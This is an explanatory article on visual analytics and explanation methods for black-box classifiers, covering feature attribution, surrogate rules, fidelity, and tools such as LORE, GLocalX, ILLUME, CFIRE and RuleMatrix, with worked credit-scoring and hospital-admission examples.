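# Visual analytics tools for understanding and checking black-box models

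## What these tools do and the ideas they use

Visual analytics tools for machine learning are interactive displays that people use to study how a model turns inputs into outputs. People need them when a model is too complex to read, or when its owner keeps its workings secret. Suppose a lender must decide whether to use a model that predicts from application forms and account records whether an applicant will repay. The model's predictions were right for most past loans, but it combines the votes of 200 decision trees, and nobody at the lender can follow how it reaches a given prediction.

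A credit model's record on past loans does not show whether it can be trusted, because a model can be right for a bad reason. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A credit model could rely on a similar accidental pattern in its training data, and tests on more data of the same kind would not reveal it.

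The lender's model is a *black box*, a model whose internals are either hidden from the observer or visible but too complex to understand. Only the complexity is a problem for the lender, since its staff can run the model on any application, real or invented. An outsider may have only a file of past decisions. Pedreschi and colleagues treat working from such a file as the harder task, and they cite a study of 500,000 credit records that shows why outsiders care. For 29% of consumers, the scores from the three main US credit bureaus differed by at least fifty points, and the bureaus did not disclose the reasons.

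*Visual analytics* combines automated analysis with linked interactive displays, under a person's direction. This definition follows *Visual Analytics* (Keim, Andrienko and colleagues, 2008), which distinguishes the field from ordinary visualisation by the role it gives automated analysis. A bar chart of a lender's defaults by age group is ordinary visualisation, but the lender is doing visual analytics if an algorithm sorts refused applicants into groups and an analyst picks one group and has the software compute what its members have in common.

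### Kinds of explanation

A *local explanation* says why the model gave one particular output, such as a bad-risk rating for an applicant who asks for 6,000 euros over 48 months. A *global explanation* describes how the model behaves over all its inputs, or a large part of them. A lender might learn from a global explanation that the model usually gives a bad rating to long loans for people with few savings.

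*Feature attribution* gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates these scores using a scheme from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. If the model predicts a 30% risk of default for the average applicant and 55% for this one, SHAP divides the 25-point difference among the features: perhaps 15 for the long duration, 12 for the low savings and minus 2 for age. LIME, another common method, makes many small changes to the application, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to them.

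A *decision rule* is a statement of the form IF conditions THEN outcome, such as IF duration is over 36 months AND savings are under 100 euros THEN bad risk. Its *coverage* is the share or number of cases that meet the conditions. If 140 of the lender's 1,000 past applicants meet them, coverage is 14%. Its *confidence* is the share of those covered cases to which the model gives the rule's outcome. If the model rates 126 of the 140 a bad risk, confidence is 90%.

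A *surrogate model* is a simpler model that an analyst trains to copy the black box's outputs and then studies in its place. The lender could run its 200 trees on the past applicants, record each decision, and train a short list of rules to predict those decisions rather than whether the applicants repaid. RuleMatrix, a tool from 2018, displays such rules as a grid.

A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average output changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. To draw one for loan duration, the software sets every applicant's duration to, say, 12 months, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's outputs. It then repeats this for other durations. The lender may see that predicted risk is flat up to 30 months and rises after that. Some of the artificial applicants will be implausible, such as someone repaying 50,000 euros in six months, and the average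 can hide groups whose predicted risk falls as duration increases.

A *counterfactual* is a case that is similar to the one in question but gets a different output from the model. If the same applicant would get a good rating for a 24-month loan, that second application is a counterfactual, and the applicant can act on it. Google's What-If Tool is built around such comparisons.

### Fidelity and accuracy

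A surrogate is only useful if it copies well. *Fidelity* is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the black box. With *b* for the black box, *g* for the surrogate and *n* cases *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is a mean of ones and zeros:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i)=b(x_i)\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 where the two outputs match and 0 where they differ. Replacing the surrogate's output with the true outcome gives the black box's accuracy.

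Suppose the lender's rules agree with the model on 920 of 1,000 applicants, while the model itself is right about 800. Fidelity is 92% and accuracy is 80%. These totals are compatible with many ways of distributing the cases, of which this is one:

| | Rules agree with model | Rules disagree with model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right about applicant | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Model wrong about applicant | 170 | 30 | 200 |
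| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

In the 200 cases in the second row, the model would turn away a good payer or accept a defaulter. Better rules would not correct any of these errors. In the 80 cases in the disagreement column, the rules misrepresent the model, so an analyst who reads them believes that the model does one thing when it does another. A better surrogate would fix this. The 170 cases in which the rules repeat the model's error are useful for finding faults, because the rules show the faulty logic.

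The rules also have their own accuracy. In the table, they are right about 780 applicants, 750 that the model also gets right and 30 that it gets wrong. Depending on where the 80 disagreements fall, that number could be anywhere from 720 to 880. At 880, the rules predict repayment better than the model does, but they make the model look more accurate than it is, because they give the right answer for 80 of the 200 applicants it gets wrong.

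A fidelity of 92% can also be misleading. If the model approves 900 of the 1,000 applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody already reaches 90%. All 80 disagreements might also fall among 100 self-employed applicants, for whom fidelity would be only 20%. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes fidelity as a comparison on the cases that trained the surrogate, but new cases make a stricter test.

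### Three problems of explanation

In 2018, Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues sorted explanation methods by the problem each one addresses, a scheme that Bodria and colleagues summarise. *Model explanation* means rebuilding the black box's whole logic in a form people can follow, usually with a global surrogate. *Outcome explanation* means giving the reasons for one output. *Black-box inspection* falls between the two in scope and produces a picture of some property of the model, such as how its output changes with age. A lender that wants to know whether its model conflicts with its policy anywhere needs model explanation, while a clerk answering a refused applicant needs outcome explanation. Someone checking how the model treats older people could use black-box inspection, such as a partial dependence plot for age.

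Doing one of these well does not mean doing the others well. Pedreschi and colleagues observe that global sets of rules are often either too simple to match the black box or too complex to read, while purely local methods never describe the whole model. They propose explaining many single cases first, then merging similar explanations step by step. This works to the extent that similar cases have similar explanations, which they assume is true of models that have not overfitted their training data.

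A surrogate may fail to explain a model even when it is faithful and legible. Andrienko, Andrienko and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, point out that people can read any small part of a decision tree with hundreds of nodes but can't comprehend the whole tree. They add that an expert can understand every condition of an accurate rule and still not see why it should hold. For example, a loan officer might read that applicants without a registered telephone are bad risks and find that the rule fits the data, but still not know whether to believe it.

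Different methods can also give different explanations of the same model. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) shows several explanations side by side for a real credit dataset of 1,000 German applicants described by 20 attributes. The model, a random forest of 200 trees, classified 75.67% of 300 test applicants correctly. In the display, each row is a feature and each column is a range of its values. Colour shows the average attribution in that range, for two versions of SHAP and for LIME. The size of an overlaid square shows how many rules taken from the forest use that range.

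The three attribution methods and the rules all showed that long loan durations and high credit amounts pushed towards a bad rating. For "other installment plans", the attribution methods agreed with each other, but the rules showed the opposite effect. The results for age partly agreed. LIME and one version of SHAP showed that being young raised the predicted risk and that several middle and higher age ranges lowered it, while the other version of SHAP showed only the effect for the youngest.

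Such conflicts need careful reading because the squares and the colours measure different things. The size of a square depends on the number of rules, however few applicants they reach, so a condition deep in the trees can produce a large square and hardly move any prediction. The two versions of SHAP, however, estimate the same kind of quantity, so the gap between them may come from the calculation and have little to do with the forest. As Kathirgamanathan and colleagues stress, agreement between descriptions does not show that the model is correct or fair.

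### Who needs to decide what

The right form for an explanation depends on its audience, which may be developers, domain experts, lay users or legal auditors, according to *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, CORDIS's report on a European research project up to September 2025.

A developer at the lender, meaning anyone who builds, tests or maintains the model, decides whether it is ready and what to repair. The loan officer is a domain expert, who knows credit but may not know machine learning, and decides whether to follow the model on each application. The applicant is a lay user, who has neither kind of expertise and wants to know whether to contest the refusal or what to change before applying again. An auditor, who may come from a regulator or a civil rights group, judges whether the lender's decisions as a whole are lawful and fair, often without access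 to the model's internals. All of them risk *over-reliance*, which is accepting a model's output or an explanation when it is wrong.

A paper can name an audience that its tool doesn't suit, which could explain why two assessments of whom these tools serve seem to differ. Andrienko and colleagues judged in 2022 that visual analytics for explaining models mostly met the needs of developers. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) classified 542 papers on visualisation and trust in models, and assigned 424 to practitioners or domain experts, 204 to AI experts, 113 to developers and 104 to beginners, with many papers in more than one group. Chatzimparmpas also found no evaluation in 196 of the papers, a smaller share than in a 2020 edition of the review.

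The small test of XALIGN supports the same conclusion. Its three participants were two visualisation experts and a meteorologist, who worked with weather data. All three agreed that they could identify the features behind a prediction, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction"; the other two were unsure. The meteorologist had more trouble than the others relating the rules to the attributions.

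### Where displays enter the work

Most of the tools follow a sequence that Shneiderman (1996) summarized in *The Eyes Have It*: overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand. The lender's analyst might start with all 1,000 applicants shown as dots, filter out those the model approved, and click a remaining dot to see that person's application and its attributions. *Linked views* are charts that share a selection, so marking the refused applicants under 25 in one chart highlights them in all the others. Shneiderman wanted the display to respond to a filter within 100 milliseconds, fast enough for people to test a hunch without losing their train of thought. Of the 525 papers that Chatzimparmpas classified by interaction, 491 cover selecting items, 395 connecting related items across the display, and 314 filtering.

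*explAIner* (Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019) places these activities in a cycle of understanding, diagnosis and refinement. Understanding the credit model means learning what inputs it takes and how it is built. Diagnosis means looking for faults, for instance by computing attributions for applicants the model got wrong. Refinement means changing the model or its data, and the cycle then starts again with the new version. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023), a review of 143 papers from 2016 to 2022, adopts the same three goals and describes them as well recognised in the field.

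explAIner is also a working system, an extension of TensorBoard, the dashboard that many developers use with Google's TensorFlow library. In the understanding view, users click on parts of a diagram of a neural network and read short explanations of them. The diagnosis view offers a toolbox of methods, LIME among them, to run on a chosen input or on a part of the network. A third view recommends changes on the basis of rules of thumb, and a bar along the display keeps the user's findings for a later report. In one example the network misread a handwritten seven. Two attribution methods marked the pixels that had influenced it, the system recommended convolutional layers, which are suited to images, and after the change the network read the digit correctly and the marked pixels were the relevant ones.

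Nine people tried the system for about an hour each: five developers, two people who used models in their work, and two novices. Spinner and colleagues did not treat people affected by a model's decisions as a separate group. Participants liked the record of findings, and many wanted to merge understanding and diagnosis into one step. Half thought the system was too complex for beginners. Several did not trust the output of the explanation methods, and developers and novices raised this concern more than the model users did. One of the researchers sat beside each participant and could guide them, and the study had no comparison group, so it is evidence about what people liked and found confusing. It did not test whether people diagnosed models more correctly with the tool than without it.

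Participants were most divided on refinement. Some asked for more ways to change a model from within the display, while others doubted that software could recommend good changes at the click of a button. Seven years later, refinement is still the least developed part of the cycle in XALIGN. Its workflow ends with domain experts correcting data, rules or explanation methods, but Kathirgamanathan and colleagues leave testing that step to future work.

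## Grouping explanations of single cases: a hospital's models

Hospital staff who want to check a model on thousands of patients cannot read a separate explanation for each one. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that groups patients with matching explanations so that an analyst can study the groups. The researchers developed it over a year with machine learning and healthcare professionals at NYU Langone Medical Center, who used it on their own models. It works for binary classifiers, which are models with two possible outputs, such as "admit" and "do not admit".

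### Explaining one patient

The explanations require only the model's inputs and outputs. Each input is a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a patient in the emergency room received a certain drug. The method derives from an algorithm David Martens and Foster Provost published in 2014 for classifying documents. *Interpreting Black-Box Classifiers Using Instance-Level Visual Explanations* (Tamagnini, Krause and colleagues, 2017) uses and describes a variant. The software deletes a feature from the patient's record, runs the model again, and keeps deleting features until the output changes. The deleted features are the explanation.

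Suppose a patient received four drugs: sodium chloride (the salt solution in an ordinary drip), a contrast medium for a scan, an antibiotic and a painkiller. The model gives a score of 0.72, and any score above 0.60 counts as a prediction of admission. The software tries deleting each drug on its own. The score falls to 0.65 without sodium chloride and to 0.66 without the antibiotic, and the other two deletions hardly change it. Sodium chloride has the largest effect, so the software deletes it first. Deleting the antibiotic as well lowers the score to 0.57, which changes the prediction to "do not admit". The explanation for this patient is therefore sodium chloride plus the antibiotic.

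Only drugs that a patient received can appear in an explanation. If the model predicts discharge because a patient received almost no drugs, the method has nothing to delete. The original algorithm also stops without explaining a case when no deletion moves the score towards the threshold, or when the explanation grows too long to read. Tamagnini and colleagues make progress on some of these cases by deleting features at random until the score starts to move, then restoring those that made no difference.

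### From all patients to one

The workflow has three levels. An analyst starts with statistics on the model's correct and incorrect decisions, then uses the explanations to see which features explain those decisions, and then opens individual patients' records to look for a cause. At the middle level, patients whose decisions are explained by exactly the same features form one group. The display shows statistics for each group, including its odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome inside the group with the odds outside it.

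Sodium chloride was one of the drugs that came up in the hospital's case study, and it can serve to follow the steps, with invented counts. Say the hospital has records of 10,000 emergency patients and admitted 2,700 of them. The analyst sees at the first level that the model raises many false alarms, meaning that it predicts admission for patients who went home. At the second level, one group consists of 400 patients for whom the model predicted admission and the explanation is sodium chloride alone. The hospital admitted 300 of them and sent 100 home. Of the other 9,600 patients, it admitted 2,400 and sent 7,200 home, so the odds ratio is

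$$\frac{300/100}{2400/7200}=9$$

The group differs sharply from the rest, but one in four of its predictions is a false alarm. At the third level, the analyst compares the records of the 100 false alarms with those of the 300 correct predictions. A clinician would know that staff give drips for many reasons, some of them minor, but the model's input data shows only that a patient had a drip.

Sodium chloride is a correct explanation for each of the 400 patients in the group, but the group is not a decision rule, IF sodium chloride THEN admit. If 3,000 patients received sodium chloride and the model predicted discharge for 1,800 of them, for example, that rule would have a confidence of only 40%.

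The case study also raised the possibility that labels were leaking. A label leaks when an input gives away the outcome in past data but would not be available when making a real prediction. If staff start a certain drug only after deciding to admit someone, a model can use that drug to predict admissions almost perfectly in old records, but it won't help a doctor who hasn't decided yet. Someone who knows when staff give the drug would recognize the leak on seeing a group of nearly flawless predictions explained by that drug alone.

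Krause and colleagues present what the hospital's team learned as hypotheses for improving the models. Their evidence is a case study whose users also co-wrote the paper, so they knew the data and the tool much better than a newcomer would. The case study shows that experts can find plausible faults this way, but not whether they find more than they would with ordinary error tables. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018) studied part of that question in *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, a work in progress in which participants could compare subsets such as correct and incorrect predictions. Aggregated explanations had a significant effect on people's ability to detect biases in data.

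### Other ways of forming groups

Tamagnini and colleagues built Rivelo, a related tool from the same year, for analysts with little knowledge of machine learning. It starts with a list of features, ranked by how often they occur in explanations. The user picks a feature, sees every explanation that contains it, and can open the cases behind each explanation, where small crosses mark the model's errors.

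They tried it on a random forest that classified 4,356 Yelp reviews of doctors as positive or negative from the presence of 2,965 words. "Dr." was a frequent explanation for positive reviews, often on its own. The reviews showed that satisfied patients tended to name their doctor, while dissatisfied ones wrote "the doctor". Some errors came from reviews that used "Dr." without a name. Others involved "great", which reviewers also used sarcastically or after "not", suggesting that the model needed a way to detect negation.

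Rivelo could explain 76.5% of the reviews, up from 64% before the random deletions and clean-up. The rest, nearly a quarter, belong to no group, and the model may not treat them like the others. Tamagnini and colleagues also tested Rivelo on records of drugs given in emergency rooms, with hospital admission as the outcome, but they did no user study.

Exact matching suits short lists of yes-or-no features, but feature attributions are lists of decimal numbers, and two loan applicants will almost never have identical ones. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) therefore clusters them by similarity. It projects the attributions onto a plane, where similar explanations lie close together, and shows which features matter in each cluster. It runs inside a computational notebook, where many data scientists write code. Five visualisation researchers and three data scientists, including staff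 of the bank Capital One, designed it for debugging, choosing features and detecting bias.

Clustering, unlike exact matching, requires choosing how many groups to form, since the same attributions can be divided into four groups or forty. Chan and colleagues treat finding a good division as partly a matter of human judgement. In their evaluation, the grouped explanations encouraged users to come up with more ideas about the model, which does not mean that they came up with more correct ones.

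### A rule for one applicant: LORE

In all three tools, a person has to draw the general conclusion. A group in Pisa has tried to automate that step, following the "local-first" proposal of Pedreschi and colleagues, which is to explain many single cases and then merge the explanations.

The local half is LORE, which Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. To explain a refused loan, LORE first creates about 1,000 artificial applicants who resemble the real one. It starts with copies of the applicant's record, and in each of ten rounds it swaps values between records, changes others at random, and keeps the records that score best. One run scores records highly if they are close to the original and the black box also refuses them, and a second run does the same for close records that it approves. Together the runs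 produce a balanced set of neighbours on both sides of the model's decision boundary, and LORE trains a small decision tree on this set.

Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a clerk aged 22 with an income of 800. The clerk's path through the tree yields the rule IF age is at most 25 AND job is clerk AND income is at most 900 THEN deny. Four other paths end in "grant", and LORE keeps those that the clerk misses by the fewest conditions:

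| Path to a loan | Conditions the clerk fails |
|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income over 900 | 1 |
| Age 18 to 25, other job | 1 |
| Age over 25, other job, income at most 1,500 | 2 |
| Age over 25, income over 1,500 | 2 |

The clerk thus learns of two counterfactuals, earning more than 900 or changing jobs. LORE counts conditions but does not check whether a person could meet them, and Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot lower their age or change their race.

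On the German credit data, the local trees matched the black box's decision for the applicant in question 92.5% of the time, against 88.0% for a single tree covering all test cases. The local trees were also shallower. The gap in fidelity was much larger, 0.988 against 0.571 on a scale from 0 to 1, but each tree was scored on the cases used to train it, and a thousand near-copies of one applicant are easier to imitate than a varied population. The 92.5% is therefore more informative, and it means that the local tree got the black box's decision wrong for about one applicant in thirteen.

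### Merging the rules: GLocalX

GLocalX turns a collection of such rules into one global set. In designing it, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) assumed that logical rules are a suitable language for explanations, that a black box is simple enough near any one case for a rule to describe it, and that similar cases have similar explanations, which can be combined into slightly more general ones.

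The algorithm begins with one rule per explained case. It measures the similarity of two rules by dividing the number of cases both cover by the number at least one covers. It then tries to merge the most similar pair, using a random batch of 128 cases. If the two rules give the same outcome, a *join* widens each condition on a shared feature to include both ranges and drops any condition that appears in only one rule. The algorithm accepts the merge only if a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules does not get worse. It repeats this until no merge helps, then discards the rules with the lowest fidelity.

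Take two rules for the lender's model, with invented counts for a batch of 128 applicants:

| Rule | Applicants covered | Model says bad risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF duration over 36 months AND savings under 100 euros THEN bad risk | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| IF duration over 30 months AND age under 25 THEN bad risk | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| Joined: IF duration over 30 months THEN bad risk | 50 | 35 | 70% |

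Ten applicants meet the conditions of both original rules, which together cover 25, so their similarity is 10/25, or 0.4. The joined rule keeps the wider range for duration and drops savings and age. It is half as long as the original pair and covers twice as many applicants. But neither original rule applied to the 25 added applicants, and the model rates only 12 of them a bad risk. GLocalX accepts the join if the gain in brevity outweighs this loss of fidelity.

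If the rules give opposite outcomes, a *cut* keeps the one with higher fidelity and narrows the other. In an example by Setzu and colleagues, the stronger rule denies loans of 10,000 or more to unemployed people aged 25 or over, and the weaker one accepts managers aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. After the cut, the weaker rule applies only to managers between 20 and 25 who ask for between 8,000 and 10,000. Because the cut works on each feature separately, it removes more than the overlap. A 40-year-old manager who asks for 9,000 met only the accepting rule before the cut and meets neither rule after it. GLocalX predicts the majority outcome for people whom no rule covers, and uses the most accurate rule when several apply.

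Setzu and colleagues tested fidelity on held-out cases and compared GLocalX with two alternatives. One pools all the local rules, and the other trains a decision tree to copy the black box without using local rules.

| Data and black box | GLocalX | All local rules pooled | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, neural network | 91.2% (5 rules) | 88.0% (6,838) | 91.7% (1,068) |
| Reoffending, neural network | 75.9% (3) | 62.7% (1,515) | 78.9% (1,014) |
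| Reoffending, random forest | 87.0% (6) | 65.8% (1,515) | 90.6% (452) |
| German credit, random forest | 78.6% (2) | 76.6% (210) | 83.0% (76) |

The decision tree had higher fidelity than GLocalX in seven of the eight comparisons in the paper, including these four. GLocalX's advantage is that it produces fewer rules, for example six instead of 452. That advantage is smaller against a tree limited to four levels, which reached 88.6% fidelity with 30 short rules for the random forest on reoffending. The German credit figures come from only 89 test applicants, so the gap there between GLocalX and the pooled rules is about two people.

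A short rule set with good fidelity can still mislead. Setzu and colleagues print six rules for a forest that predicts reoffending, with a fidelity of 86%. One rule predicts that men under 45 with four or more prior offences will not reoffend, and another predicts that people with fewer than two prior offences and little time in prison will. The accompanying statistics suggest the reverse, since people covered by the "will reoffend" rules had 9.9 prior offences on average and those covered by the others had 2.8. The outcomes were probably swapped in print. A reader who knows the subject would notice this at once, but the fidelity figure does not reveal it.

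### ILLUME: from one global model to single cases

*Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) presents ILLUME, the latest method from Pisa, which reverses the order by first training one surrogate for all cases and then deriving each local explanation from it. An ordinary linear surrogate gives income the same weight for everybody, so it misses cases where income matters more or less than usual. ILLUME instead uses a neural network to produce a separate table of weights for each applicant. These weights combine the applicant's features into a few new variables. One simple model, shared by all applicants, then predicts the black box's decision from those variables.

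If the simple model is a logistic regression with coefficients *β*, and *W* is the applicant's table of weights, the score for feature *j* is

$$\psi_j=\sum_{r}\beta_r W_{j,r}$$

where *r* runs over the new variables. Piaggesi and colleagues use the example of Alice, whom a model refuses a loan and whose scores are −0.2 for age, 0.8 for income and 0.5 for education. With two new variables and coefficients of 2 and 1, the following invented weights would produce those scores:

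| Feature | Weight in variable 1 | Weight in variable 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.3 | 0.4 | 2 × (−0.3) + 1 × 0.4 = −0.2 |
| Income | 0.4 | 0 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Education | 0 | 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

For another applicant, the coefficients stay at 2 and 1, but the weights change. If the simple model is a decision tree, the same translation produces rules. Once trained, ILLUME is faster than LORE because it doesn't have to generate new artificial neighbours for each explanation. Piaggesi and colleagues report that its explanations are more accurate, robust and faithful than those of existing methods, on synthetic data with known logic and on 18 real datasets. None of their four research questions is about how people use the explanations.

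ILLUME also treats the third assumption of GLocalX differently. Its training penalises weights that change abruptly between similar applicants, so similar cases get similar explanations. This makes the explanations more stable, but it could hide cases where the black box treats similar applicants differently. Where the surrogate disagrees with the black box about an applicant, ILLUME uses the explanation for the most similar applicant who received the same decision and on whom the two models agree. Piaggesi and colleagues call this "perfect fidelity", although it means that a refused applicant could be given an explanation produced for someone else.

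The single surrogate doesn't give a readable global picture either, because its variables mean something different for each person. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes ILLUME as a complex global surrogate that becomes interpretable when applied to individual inputs. ILLUME came out of the European XAI project (2019–2025), and a follow-up grant is meant to extend it to pharmacology and cancer research. The plans include a conversational interface and support for genetic data, images and time series.

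### When local explanations add up

The GLocalX experiments with pooled rules most directly test whether many local explanations together form a global one. For the neural network that predicts reoffending, the 1,515 pooled rules had a fidelity of 62.7%, although nearly all of them were presumably right about their own case. Three merged rules had a fidelity 13 points higher. Keeping more rules after merging did not help either. On the income data, fidelity was 87.2% with 53 rules and 91.1% with the best ten.

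A local rule can fail elsewhere because it omits features that barely varied among the cases it was built from. Suppose LORE explains the refusal of an applicant with no savings. If nearly all the artificial neighbours also have low savings, the tree will not split on savings, and the rule may read IF duration is over 36 months THEN bad risk. This rule is correct throughout the neighbourhood, but it doesn't include the neighbourhood's limits. It therefore also covers an applicant with a duration over 36 months and 20,000 euros in the bank, for whom it is wrong.

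Merging can repair this only by checking rules against cases from other parts of the data. GLocalX does this with its batches, and Setzu and colleagues concede that without any knowledge of the data, merging would be pure logic, with no way to judge the result. They found that artificial data was good enough, since fidelity fell by about three points at most when GLocalX had only the local rules and an estimate of how the features were distributed. A random sample of the local rules also gave nearly the same fidelity as the full set, so knowing how widely each rule holds seems to matter more than having many rules.

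*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) builds a global rule set more cautiously. The method finds combinations of features that local explanations often mark as important together. For each combination, it draws the smallest possible box around cases with the same prediction and keeps cases with different predictions in separate boxes. It then selects a small number of boxes that cover the data. Every condition has a lower and an upper limit taken from real cases, so a rule for loans of 37 to 60 months would not apply to a loan of 72 months, whereas a GLocalX join can remove a limit entirely. Because of these limits, some new cases fall outside every box.

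Averages of feature attributions have a similar weakness. If a long loan adds 15 points of risk for half the applicants and subtracts 15 for the other half, the average is zero, and loan length appears irrelevant. Averaging the absolute values gives 15, which shows that loan length matters but not which applicants it helps or hurts. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, found that the choice of aggregation matters, and that LIME's own measure of global importance did not reliably represent a model's overall behaviour. Groups like those of Krause and colleagues or SUBPLEX avoid losing this information about direction, because the two halves of the applicants would end up in different groups.

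The result also depends on the local method, because methods can disagree, as they did on the German credit data. None is best for every model, so Müller and colleagues let CFIRE work with several and choose between them. The choice strongly affected the quality of the final rules. They also trained 50 equally accurate models for each of 14 tasks, because models with the same accuracy can reach the same prediction for different reasons. CFIRE found suitable rules for nearly all 700 models, but each set of rules describes only one model. A hospital that retrains its admissions model on new patients would have to compute the explanations and form the groups again, even if the model's accuracy had not changed.

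## Approximating a neural network with rules: RuleMatrix and SuRE

RuleMatrix and SuRE each train one surrogate directly on the black box's outputs and give people an interactive display for reading it. This is simpler than the approach of GLocalX and CFIRE, which build global rules from explanations of single cases. Enrico Bertini, who helped develop the hospital tool, worked on both RuleMatrix and SuRE.

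The two tools have different audiences. Ming, Qu and Bertini (*RuleMatrix*, 2018) wanted to help domain experts, such as doctors, who have to work with models but know little about machine learning. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, 2022) designed SuRE for data scientists and developers.

### From a neural network to a list of rules

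RuleMatrix needs the model's training data and a way to run the model, but not the model's internals. It works in four steps.

It first estimates how the features in the training data are distributed. For features that are categories, such as housing status, it counts how often each combination occurs. For numerical features, it estimates a smooth distribution within each combination. The probability of a case with categories *c* and numbers *z* is then

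$$f(c,z)=\Pr(c)\,f(z\mid c)$$

Second, the software draws artificial cases from this distribution. In effect, it picks a real case and adds a little random noise to its numbers, so a 31-year-old tenant who asks for 6,000 euros might become a 33-year-old tenant who asks for 5,800. Third, it runs the black box on these artificial cases and records the outputs. Fourth, an algorithm called Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists learns an ordered list of rules that predicts those outputs. The analyst can set how strongly the algorithm favors short lists and short rules.

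The artificial cases are needed because the list has to match the black box on cases outside the training data, and a small dataset may contain too few examples to learn from. The analyst can label as many cases as needed by running the black box on them.

In an ordered list, each case goes to the first rule whose conditions it meets, and a default rule at the end covers the rest. This makes single rules easy to misread. Ming and colleagues describe an imaginary medical student who studies 12 rules extracted from a network that classifies breast cell samples. The third rule classifies a sample as benign if its chromatin score is 1 or lower, and the student concludes that this score is a quick way to identify benign cells. But the rule applies only to samples that the first two rules did not cover, and the first classifies any sample with an adhesion score above 5 as malignant. The list therefore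 classifies a sample with a chromatin score of 1 and an adhesion score of 8 as malignant.

### Why higher fidelity needs a longer list

Ming and colleagues tested the method on seven public datasets. For each, they trained neural networks with one, two and four hidden layers, and a support vector machine, another classifier that is hard to interpret. The table gives the average percentage fidelity over ten runs.

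| Dataset | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 95.5 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.9 |
| Wine | 93.1 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Iris | 96.3 | 97.9 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pima diabetes | 89.6 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| Abalone | 88.5 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| Bank marketing | 96.4 | 92.1 | 89.1 | 97.0 |
| Adult incomes | 95.0 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 96.7 |

Fidelity ranges from about 87% to 98%. For bank marketing, it was seven percentage points lower with a four-layer network than with a one-layer network, so deeper networks can be harder to copy. The table has no baseline, such as the fidelity of always guessing the model's most common output, so it is hard to judge how much better the rules are than a simple guess.

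The analyst can usually raise fidelity by accepting more rules. Each condition in a rule compares one feature with a fixed number, whereas a neural network can weigh features against each other. Suppose a model approves a loan whenever the applicant's savings exceed the amount requested, and both are spread evenly between 0 and 10,000 euros. The rule IF savings are over 5,000 THEN approve, with refusal as the default, matches the model for 75% of applicants. Five rules do better if each handles a 2,000-euro range of loans, for example IF the loan is 4,000 to 6,000 AND savings are over 5,000 THEN approve. With *k* such rules, fidelity is

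$$1-\frac{1}{4k}$$

which gives 95% for five rules, 97.5% for ten and 99% for 25. Halving the remaining disagreement always takes twice as many rules.

Ming and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they varied the number of artificial cases from a quarter to eight times the size of the training data. Fidelity generally rose with more cases, but the lists became much longer. They recommend starting with as many artificial cases as real ones, then adding more until fidelity is good enough or the list passes a limit such as 60 rules.

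Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, measured the trade-off for a tool they built as a follow-up to RuleMatrix. It uses a decision tree as the surrogate, and users can click on a branch to collapse it and see how much fidelity they lose. For a neural network trained on credit data from the company FICO, they obtained these results:

| Maximum depth of tree | Nodes | Fidelity |
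|---|---|---|
| 6 | 101 | 94.2% |
| 8 | 203 | 97.7% |
| 10 | 291 | 99.3% |
| 12 | 319 | 99.9% |
| 14 | 325 | 100% |

Raising the tree's fidelity from 94.2% to 100% more than triples its size. Di Castro and Bertini don't mention separate test cases, and a deep tree can reach 100% by memorising its training cases, so fidelity is probably lower for new applicants.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) presents the choice of a surrogate *g* as a minimisation problem. Using fidelity and the number of nodes, it becomes

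$$\min_{g}\;\left[1-\text{fidelity}(g)\right]+\lambda\cdot\text{nodes}(g)$$

where *λ* is the loss of fidelity that the analyst would accept to remove one node. If *λ* is 0.0005, the tree with 101 nodes scores 0.058 + 0.051 = 0.109 and beats the tree with 203 nodes, which scores 0.125. If *λ* is 0.0002, the scores are 0.078 and 0.064, and the tree with 203 nodes is the best of the five. The right value depends on who will read the tree and for what purpose.

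### Reading the matrix

RuleMatrix draws the list as a grid with a row for each rule and a column for each feature. Where a rule has a condition on a feature, the cell contains a small histogram of that feature with a grey box over the range that meets the condition. Someone interested in age can compare every condition on it by looking down the age column, whereas in a written list those conditions could be anywhere in a rule. A coloured number at the end of each row gives the predicted class and its probability.

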